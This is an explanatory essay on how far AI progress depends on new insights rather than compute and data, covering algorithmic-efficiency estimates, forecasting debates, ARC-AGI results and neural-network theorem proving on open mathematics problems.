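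The remaining evidence is mixed. Human communities became more capable through general ideas, such as the scientific method, and through the slow accumulation of specific ones, such as potato farming and plastics. By 2010, AI had advanced through both general methods and special tricks. Salamon and colleagues conclude only that the evidence "weakly" suggests intelligence is relatively intelligible, and they call it extremely preliminary.

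The two extremes that Salamon and colleagues described leave out an important case, which has since appeared in neural networks. Gradient descent is a simple principle, but it has produced systems with much of the opacity they had expected from a collection of tricks. A logic-based AGI could turn out the same way if a short learning rule wrote millions of axioms for it. Its builders might then need only one insight, whose date would be hard to forecast, and still get a system that people could not understand.

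## How far does progress in neural networks depend on insights too?

Building today's neural networks took gradient descent and also ideas about how to calculate the gradients, how to arrange the units and what to train the networks on. A few of these ideas seem to account for most of the gains, and growing compute has made some of them more valuable. But estimates of how much ideas have contributed differ enormously, and researchers still disagree about whether AGI needs another big idea.

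### What the main ideas made possible

Backpropagation made it practical to train networks with many weights. Without it, each update of AlexNet would have needed about 60 million forward passes instead of the equivalent of three. If the price of computing halved every two years, cheaper hardware alone would take almost fifty years to make up the difference.

The transformer solved a different problem by removing the need to read text in order. Until 2017, most networks for text were recurrent, meaning they read one token at a time and kept a running summary. A recurrent network can't process the thousandth token until it has finished the 999th, so most of a parallel chip sits idle. Early information also has to survive every later update. If each update preserved 99% of it, 0.004% would be left after 999 updates. The LSTM, then the most successful kind of recurrent network, greatly reduces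 this loss but still has to read in order.

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and his colleagues at Google dropped the running summary. A transformer calculates three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. To decide how much token i should draw on token j, it multiplies i's query by j's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

score = (query of i · key of j) / √d

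Here d is the length of the lists. A standard formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the token receives an average of the values, weighted by these shares. In "Mary took the cup to the kitchen and filled it", suppose the scores for "it" are 3 for "cup" and 1 each for "Mary" and "kitchen", and ignore the other words. The shares are then 79%, 11% and 11%, so "it" mostly receives information about the cup.

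This way, any token can draw on any earlier one in a single step, however far apart they are. During training, the network can also process all the tokens of a text at once, as large matrix products. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Translation networks had used attention since 2014, so the main new idea was that a network could do without recurrence.

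Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks let models improve by practice instead of only imitating text. The basic method dates from the early 1990s, but it needs a model that sometimes succeeds. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will find a correct answer within 16 attempts on only about one problem in 600. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will do so on about four problems in five. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by Beren Millidge, attributes the recent success of reinforcement learning partly to language models having become good enough to earn some reward. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

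### Measuring the contribution of ideas

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the old result with half the compute, it has an efficiency gain of 2. Multiplying actual compute by the efficiency gain gives "effective compute", the amount the old method would have needed for the same result.

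An early attempt, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 the most efficient image classifier needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to match AlexNet's accuracy. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why such a figure depends on the target accuracy. An old network can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes newer ideas look unimportant, but it may never reach a very hard one, which makes those ideas seem responsible for all the progress.

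Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used a statistical model to avoid relying on one target. They took the scaling law for loss and assumed that later networks behave as if they were larger and had more training text:

effective N = N × e^(g × years), and similarly for D

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates, from about 230 models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain a year. Over nine years, this amounts to a factor of 22,000, while the compute actually used grew about a millionfold. Depending on the models compared, 60–95% of the improvement came from scaling and the rest from algorithms. The paper estimates that the transformer's contribution was equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute, with a range from 3 to 46.

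This is a useful history, but the factor of 22,000 is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain that large. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who led the work, has since acknowledged a serious weakness in the model, which assumes that every laboratory has equally good software in a given year. Correcting this could make the estimated growth rate far lower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a capability score that combines 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability S depends on its training compute F like this:

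S = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability improves with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With the central values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, that factor is about 6.

This calculation is very sensitive to k, because k divides a number inside an exponential. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models, each of which Meta had trained at several sizes with the same methods. The Llama 2 family implies a yearly gain by a factor of about 4, and the Llama 3.1 family a factor of about 20. With the other uncertainties included, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

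*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, addresses the narrower question of how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. MIRI found the models that reached each of several levels of benchmark performance with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, and fitted a line to the models at each level. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Taking other evidence into account, MIRI expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

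Catching up is easier than leading because a follower can train on a leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A rapid fall in the compute needed to catch up therefore doesn't imply that new ideas are arriving rapidly.

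A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also objected that the separate lines were inconsistent, with gains ranging from about 2× to nearly 30,000× a year. Newer models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and reasoning models use compute at run time that the method doesn't count. Even so, the critic's own forecast implied a fall of about 13-fold in a year. Both sides agreed that catching up is much faster than threefold a year and disagreed mainly about how much to trust the method.

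*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three sources that give halving times of six to eight months. They measure different things, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. One is the 2024 study of training compute, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third starts from falling prices and subtracts the effect of cheaper hardware.

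### Better ideas or better data?

Epoch AI's best guess is that software improved tenfold a year. At that rate, it would have improved about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released in December 2024. Yet both models are transformers and work in broadly similar ways, and none of the published design changes looks large enough to explain that much improvement.

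Progress in neural networks has come partly from better training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while updating the design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked. The 2025 text came from a much larger crawl of the web, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will help a model.

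Using both improvements together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, well below the 44 expected from multiplying the two factors. Patel and Han also doubt that their result holds for frontier models. Small models have little room for bad text, but a very large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think new designs helped more by making additional compute usable than by saving it, for example by keeping very large training runs stable.

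Much of this data work is closer to routine work than to insight. An engineer can train a small model on each of two collections, keep the collection that produces the better model, and repeat. Companies also buy a lot of this work from suppliers such as Surge AI, which had annual revenue of over $1 billion. Forecasters who count all software progress as new ideas will therefore overestimate how often neural networks have needed an insight.

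### Ideas that pay off at large scale

Some ideas also become more valuable as compute grows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions, ways of encoding word order, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers. Most of these saved less than half the compute. The separate gains, including the one from replacing an LSTM with a transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9.

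They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. But an early transformer without the later improvements had almost the same scaling curve as a modern one, shifted by a constant factor.

The scaling law explains the difference. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is a₁/C^α for the old method and a₂/C^β for the new one. The new method matches the old one's result with C/f compute, where:

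f = (a₁/a₂)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the last factor is 1 and the saving is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the saving grows with C. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that C^(1 − α/β) roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would therefore have grown every year even if nobody had improved the transformer.

Extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the numbers are:

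| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total gain (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Correcting the balance between parameters and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the improvements with a constant gain | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The second row is the change from Kaplan and colleagues' advice to Hoffmann and colleagues', and its value also depends on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be as low as 20, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

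Gundlach and colleagues also show that the rate of progress depends on what new models are compared with. In one example, they consider a series of transformers that use specialised sub-networks, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who used the LSTM as the baseline could therefore observe exponential algorithmic progress for years during which nobody had a new idea.

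*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve capability only when there is enough training compute to use them. In the simplest version, capability is the smaller of two numbers, the quality of the algorithms and the amount of compute. If compute stays at 100, raising algorithm quality from 1,000 to 10,000 leaves capability at 100.

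The same work calls the evidence for scale-dependence conclusive, which seems too strong. Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that they extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude, so small errors in the exponents would greatly change the total. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Capabilities also improved in the year before Epoch AI's article without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than scale-dependent ideas do.

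The table puts the yearly estimates side by side.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (Epoch AI's later revision) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Cost of catching up | 20× | 2–200× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known ideas, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× | Not given |
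| Patel and Han | Designs and text at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.6× | 1.5–1.65× |

The two lowest figures come from controlled experiments on small models, and the others come from comparisons of published models. This is roughly what one would expect if ideas help larger models more, but the experiments also leave out post-training and many of the ways companies improve their data, which could also explain their lower figures.

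Compute also affects which ideas people find. An idea that helps only large models will look useless in a small experiment, and one that works in a small model may fail in a large one. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most algorithmic innovations would never have happened if computing had stayed at the same price, because researchers could not have afforded the necessary trial and error. Nobody can rerun history to check this, but it fits the transformer, whose main advantages appear with a lot of parallel hardware.

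This makes neural progress look smoother to a forecaster than the supply of ideas behind it. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, most of the gain came from one change of design in 2017. Under the previous section's waiting model, a process with so few large steps should be hard to predict. But compute grew steadily, and the benefit of that one idea grew with it, which produced a fairly regular trend. The trend could continue for as long as compute grows and the existing ideas keep scaling, but forecasters can't use it to predict when the next idea of that size will come.

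### The dispute over biological anchors

The best-known forecast to treat ideas as a smooth trend is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. She estimated how much compute it would take to train, with 2020 methods, a transformative AI, meaning one with effects comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her "biological anchors" included the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, the computation done by all the brains in evolutionary history, and the compute needed to train a network about as powerful as the brain. She gave most of the weight to the last kind.

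The middle of her distribution was around 10³⁵ FLOP, over 300 billion times as much as GPT-3 used. Cheaper hardware and larger budgets would close part of this gap. New ideas would close the rest by halving the compute required every two to three years. The median date was around 2050.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the rate for ideas. To close a gap of 11.5 orders of magnitude in 30 years, effective compute has to grow about 2.4-fold a year. If ideas halve the requirement every 2.5 years, they contribute a factor of 1.3, which leaves about 1.8 for hardware and spending. Replacing 1.3 with the factor of 3 that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 raises the total to 5.5, and the gap closes in about 16 years, in 2036. (Cotra's actual model had changing growth rates and limits on how far ideas could go.)

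In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the method itself. He argued that AGI will probably use computation very differently from both the brain and the networks of 2020. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have forecast AGI by asking when computers would have 20 watts of power. A new paradigm can change the compute required by an unknown factor, so a smooth curve fitted to progress within the old paradigm is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

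Carl Shulman replied in the comments that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour applied to AI had grown by only a few. He thought hardware also explained more of the progress in experiments that separate the two, especially if you count the software improvements that better hardware made possible. Forecasters should therefore use compute, labour and time, but weight compute most heavily.

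Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, objected that constant labour doesn't mean constant algorithms, because the same number of researchers will keep inventing new ones. She asked whether any reasonable amount of extra compute would let alpha-beta pruning match AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, or let a 1960s-style chatbot match GPT-3. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm improves with compute over a limited range and then levels off, but that new algorithms extend the range and researchers usually find one by the time they need it. Kosoy thought it suspicious that the relation between compute and performance would stay smooth across such different methods.

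Chess gives some support to both sides. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 computer championship with a modern one. For play at the 1995 level, modern software would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 50, while modern hardware would have reduced the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. But for play at the 2015 level, software mattered much more, because the old program could hardly reach that level on any hardware. Shulman's argument works best for explaining how a field reached its past results, and Kosoy's works best for results that existing methods can't reach.

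In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast on Astral Codex Ten. According to Epoch AI's summary, he thinks her date may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated software progress. Her more recent estimate is probably in the 2030s. According to the discussion below the review, only one study of algorithmic progress in neural networks existed when she wrote, and it compared image classifiers with AlexNet. She chose a slower rate than the study had found, partly because progress on a benchmark can exaggerate progress on everything else. Rounding the rate up instead of down would still have given a date far too late, but most of her other assumptions held up.

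One commenter instead suspected social pressure, and thought that if the rate had been higher, Cotra might have adjusted something else to keep the result respectable. She later listed about five changes that shortened her forecast, none of which was simply a faster rate for ideas, so the model had room for such adjustments. But there is no direct evidence that she made any for that reason, and her use of the only available study is enough to explain the error.

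The review only partly supports Yudkowsky. Ideas did reduce the compute required faster than Cotra assumed, and the error was large enough to make her forecast date wrong. But he had said that no such curve would be useful, and her curve, with a faster rate, now gives dates that many forecasters find plausible, though it is still unknown whether they are right. Another commenter on his essay, Jacob Cannell, argued that important advances tend to change how performance scales with compute instead of improving performance steadily. Gundlach and colleagues' result for the transformer supports that version of the criticism.

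### Is another big idea needed?

In a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, 76% of those who answered thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conducted the survey for a report published in March 2025.

This is good evidence of what AI researchers believed in early 2025, but weaker evidence about AGI. The question covered only scaling, so a respondent who expected two more modest improvements to be enough could give the same answer as one who expected to wait a century. Reasoning models were also only a few months old.

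Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, gives more specific reasons. In September 2026 he told the French magazine Alliancy that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn a model of the physical world and predict the consequences of actions in abstract terms, without predicting every word or pixel. He has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of going irreparably wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability:

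(1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is almost never correct. The formula is right if errors are independent and permanent, but reasoning models often notice and correct their mistakes. The newer models that McFadyen and colleagues tested mostly kept improving on research mathematics as their token budget grew to 10 million, which would be impossible if errors accumulated as the formula predicts. LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to answer with scores on written tests.

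Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbols. In September 2026 he disputed claims that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI. Reliability on unfamiliar cases could well require new ideas, even if scores on most benchmarks keep rising without them.

People on the other side mostly rely on trends. A commenter defending the Astral Codex Ten review wrote that AI could match people on tasks of about six hours, and that this length was doubling every five months. Five more years at that rate would bring it to tasks of months or years, which covers most of what people do. Ho and colleagues made a similar forecast in 2025, extrapolating to tasks of about 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range from under 3 weeks to 30 weeks. A sceptic replied that this assumes current methods can reach AGI at all, and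 that if they can't, the date could be decades later.

The trend already includes the effects of new ideas, so neither side can settle this question by pointing to it. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.35 points a year on their scale before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A forecast made in September 2024 from the earlier trend would have been slightly too low. The acceleration looks like the effect of an idea, although its estimated start came some months before the first reasoning models, and the study's method often detects accelerations in artificial data that contain none.

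### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests are useful here because their designers wanted to measure something that more training data would not easily supply. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers should not help much.

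For years, making language models larger did little to improve their scores on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle tests. The foundation reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing per puzzle. By 2026 the foundation had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a cost of $0.52 per puzzle.

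ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small interactive environments that come without instructions. The player has to discover the goal and the rules by acting. People can solve all of the environments. The foundation's 2026 reports give these scores:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at release | 0.5% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
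| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with the others. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. The two results for Astra come from the same day, so they don't show progress over time. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

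On the first test, several years of bigger pretraining runs gained about five points, and reinforcement learning on reasoning then gained about seventy. That counts against the view that scaling up an existing method is always enough. But o3 was still a transformer, its basic training method was decades old, and reaching the highest score took a great deal of run-time compute. The advance was closer to a successful combination of known ideas than to a discovery like the transformer.

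Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose too fast for growth in training compute to explain easily. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, it would roughly double in the six months between the first and last scores. Companies could have trained their models on similar games once they had seen the new format, which would be grind, or found better methods that they haven't published. The gap between Astra's two scores is easier to interpret. The model was the same, so the 37 extra points depended on the software around it rather than on a larger network or a longer training run.

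## Can neural networks supply what logic-based systems lack?

In mathematics, neural networks now supply much of the guidance that logical search lacked. They also make explicit knowledge much easier to write down, though somebody still has to check it. During 2026 they solved open problems that mathematicians cared about, which makes it harder to argue that no amount of compute can produce an insight. But most of the ideas that logic-based AI lacks have not been stated as exactly as those problems were.

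### A network that suggests, a program that checks

Suppose a program has to prove that for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n. It uses Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step of a formal proof. The program applies small commands called tactics, and after each one Lean shows what remains to be proved.

A good first tactic defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all the numbers from 1 to n. If n is 4, then n! + 1 is 25 and p is 5. Proving that p is larger than n is then routine, because a prime no larger than n would divide n! and so couldn't also divide n! + 1. The hard part is thinking of n! + 1. A chess player chooses among about 35 moves, but a tactic can contain any expression, so an exhaustive search has no natural limit even at the first step.

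AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, uses a neural network to make such suggestions. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state of the proof. It suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.
2. A search program tries the tactics in Lean, which returns the new state after each valid one. The search concentrates on the branches with the best estimates.
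3. When nothing remains to be proved on a branch, Lean checks the complete proof.
4. Training on the results makes successful tactics more probable and the estimates more accurate. The improved network then starts again on other problems.

The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then from 300,000 single steps in human-written proofs. The loop used about 80,000 processor-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's chips running for 20 days.

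A network that suggests tactics can greatly shrink the search for a proof. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 plausible tactics at each step, which gives 10²⁰ possible ten-step chains. If the network's top three suggestions always include a right tactic, only 59,049 chains are left to search. If they include one 95% of the time at each step, a ten-step proof stays within reach about 60% of the time. Guidance also makes extra compute more useful. By the formula for search depth given earlier, 360 times as much compute adds 1.3 steps with 100 choices per step and 5.4 steps with three.

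With only 300 rounds of search per problem, the fully trained AlphaProof solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Earlier versions of the network could not reach that level even with vastly more search. After training, increasing the search 360-fold, from two processor-minutes to twelve processor-hours per problem, raised the success rate by a little over ten percentage points on two hard benchmarks. Extra training on variants of each problem added another 15 points but took up to hundreds of processor-days per problem.

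AlphaProof's network guides the search for proofs, which McCarthy had wanted to do with advice written as explicit sentences. The network learns this guidance in training and stores it in weights that nobody can read. So for theorem proving, training seems to have removed the need for one of the ideas he was waiting for.

### Was the logic engine needed?

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the contest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that solving four of the six problems put the two systems at silver-medal level. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and the computation took days, whereas contestants get nine hours.

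A year later, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level by solving five of the six problems. According to a discussion in the Lean community (2025), it worked without the internet, code or Lean, and had about as much time as the students. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The programmer Simon Willison thought the lack of tools was the most notable thing about the result.

So a system can find Olympiad-level proofs without a logic engine. The comparison is weaker evidence of which method is better, because the problems were different, the second model had another year of progress behind it, and OpenAI has published little about how it was trained. A logic engine may have helped in ways that a contest can't measure.

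The clearest loss was certainty, because people had to read and grade the 2025 proofs. That is manageable for six problems with known solutions but harder for research. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but experts had found a mistake in one that it had been confident about. The second round needed thirty referees to judge 39 submissions.

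In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model spent about 88 hours developing the solution and 17 hours formalising and verifying it. AlphaProof had used logic during its search for a proof, whereas OpenAI's model used it afterwards to check the solution.

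Finding answers and being certain of them are harder to separate during training. AlphaProof could practise on millions of problems without known solutions only because Lean reliably distinguished correct proofs from plausible but wrong ones. If a checker sometimes accepts a bad argument, the network learns to write more like it. Reliable checking on practice problems therefore made AlphaProof better at solving new ones.

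### Translating text into logic

Training AlphaProof required far more formal problems than people had written. Its builders adapted a Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, which produced around 80 million formal statements. That is more than Cyc's hand-written collection, although many of the statements are different translations of the same problem.

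This is called automatic formalisation. Its accuracy was modest, with a success rate of 60% at the first attempt, according to DAIR.AI's summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. AlphaProof could still train on bad translations because they are mathematical statements it can practise proving or disproving, but proving a mistranslated statement doesn't help someone who wants the answer to the original question.

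Some translation errors come from conventions. When Lean subtracts 5 from 3 as natural numbers, the result is 0, because natural numbers can't be negative, and a translator who forgets this can turn a hard problem into a trivial one. Other errors come from words with several meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a question about the "density" of a set of numbers, which mathematicians define in several ways. An AI system disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third. Lean would accept both results, and neither would contain a logical error.

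Even a correct formal proof may not match the paper it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, in which case the formally checked proof is one that the paper doesn't explain.

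Translation goes better when the statements are short and written by careful people. For a benchmark described below, Epoch AI had AI systems translate 18 conjectures, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom reviewed every one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says the translations had passed an initial review but that errors might remain. Translating whole proofs takes much more work. An OpenAI model settled one geometrical conjecture in 18 pages of ordinary mathematics. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library, which suggests that mathematics has a knowledge bottleneck too.

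Outside mathematics, the words are vaguer and there is no library of exact definitions. "Every guest needs a table" and "every guest needs a fork" have the same grammar, but a dinner needs one table and many forks:

- Table: ∃t ∀g Needs(g, t), meaning that there is one table that all the guests need.
- Fork: ∀g ∃f Needs(g, f), meaning that each guest needs some fork, possibly a different one.

(The second formula also needs a clause specifying that no two guests share a fork.) McCarthy had found that Cyc could not make this distinction. A current language model would probably translate both sentences correctly, because its training data includes a great deal of text about dinners. But then the network already contains the knowledge needed for the translation, and the benefit of the logical version is less obvious.

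*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker et al., 2025) gives two examples of what can still go wrong. In one, a language model read a story about a family and correctly extracted who was related to whom, but the program that received these facts had no rule that led to the answer. In the other, a program used a decision tree from a forestry database to identify plants from the edge, shape and texture of their leaves. The neural network often couldn't tell from a photograph whether a leaf was smooth or finely serrated, and people asked about the leaves' texture agreed little more often than chance would predict. Translating the input into symbols more accurately would solve neither problem, because the first program lacked a rule and the second needed information that the photograph doesn't contain.

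No tool can check common-sense rules the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. A proof assistant can show that a rule about dogs on leads contradicts another rule, but not that it is false of real dogs. Suppose a network writes a million everyday rules and 99% are right. That leaves 10,000 false ones, and a conclusion that depends on 20 randomly chosen rules has an 18% chance of using at least one false rule. Networks have probably made it easy to write rules like Cyc's. Most of the remaining work is checking them, which people can't yet hand over to a machine that is more reliable than the one that wrote them.

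### Sixty-eight open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems of very uneven quality. Some claims that AI had solved them have been embarrassing. In October 2025, for example, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. But The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had only found existing papers that Bloom, who runs a website of the problems, didn't know about.

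FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI published in September 2026, avoids this difficulty fairly well. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August and that he thought would earn a human solver a paper in a leading journal. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human help, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. Four other models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

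At $300 an attempt and a success rate of 3%, a solution costs about $10,000, which is cheap for a result of that standard. Epoch AI then spent more, less systematically, and Astra's total rose to five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
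| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, the easiest to explain, concerns sets of numbers in which every selection has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest of n such numbers can be, and conjectured that it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before 2026 brought it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

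The successes were unevenly spread. Ten of the 14 came from two problems, while 172 attempts at 56 of the others all failed. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, the results would have been more mixed. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, problem 74 required insight from human mathematicians but was grind for Astra, because every attempt succeeded for less than $300. Giving this model a few more attempts was not enough to solve most of the remaining problems, and nobody could have said beforehand which problems it would be enough for.

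According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures on the list had solutions by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from an OpenAI release that month. A better model seems to have achieved more than repeated attempts by the old one, which fits the general pattern that more capable models gain more from extra thinking time.

The requirement to write everything in Lean may hide some ability, because a model can find a good argument but exhaust its budget while formalising it. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solving an open problem doesn't guarantee a significant new idea. A famous conjecture can need only a small, overlooked change to a known method. They expect mathematicians to take some time to work out which of these five required a significant new idea.

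### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October was much larger and much less controlled. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published the results it considered significant. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked it to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without those, outsiders can't judge how reliable the model is.

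Verification was still incomplete in late November, when about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one had a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, with some serious errors among the unformalised ones. The advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted did not endorse the findings.

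Many new theorems would remain even under a pessimistic estimate of the error rate. Some of the work also looks like insight in the ordinary sense. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that drew on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and within days people had used related techniques on other important problems.

On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which bears directly on logical search. The hypothesis states that, for some fixed δ greater than zero, every algorithm for SAT problems with n variables and three options per clause needs at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. If it is false, then for any δ greater than zero, however small, some algorithm solves these problems in about 2^(δn) steps, and a thousand times more compute lets it handle about 10/δ more variables. With δ at 0.1, that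 is 100 extra variables, compared with 10 for trying every assignment.

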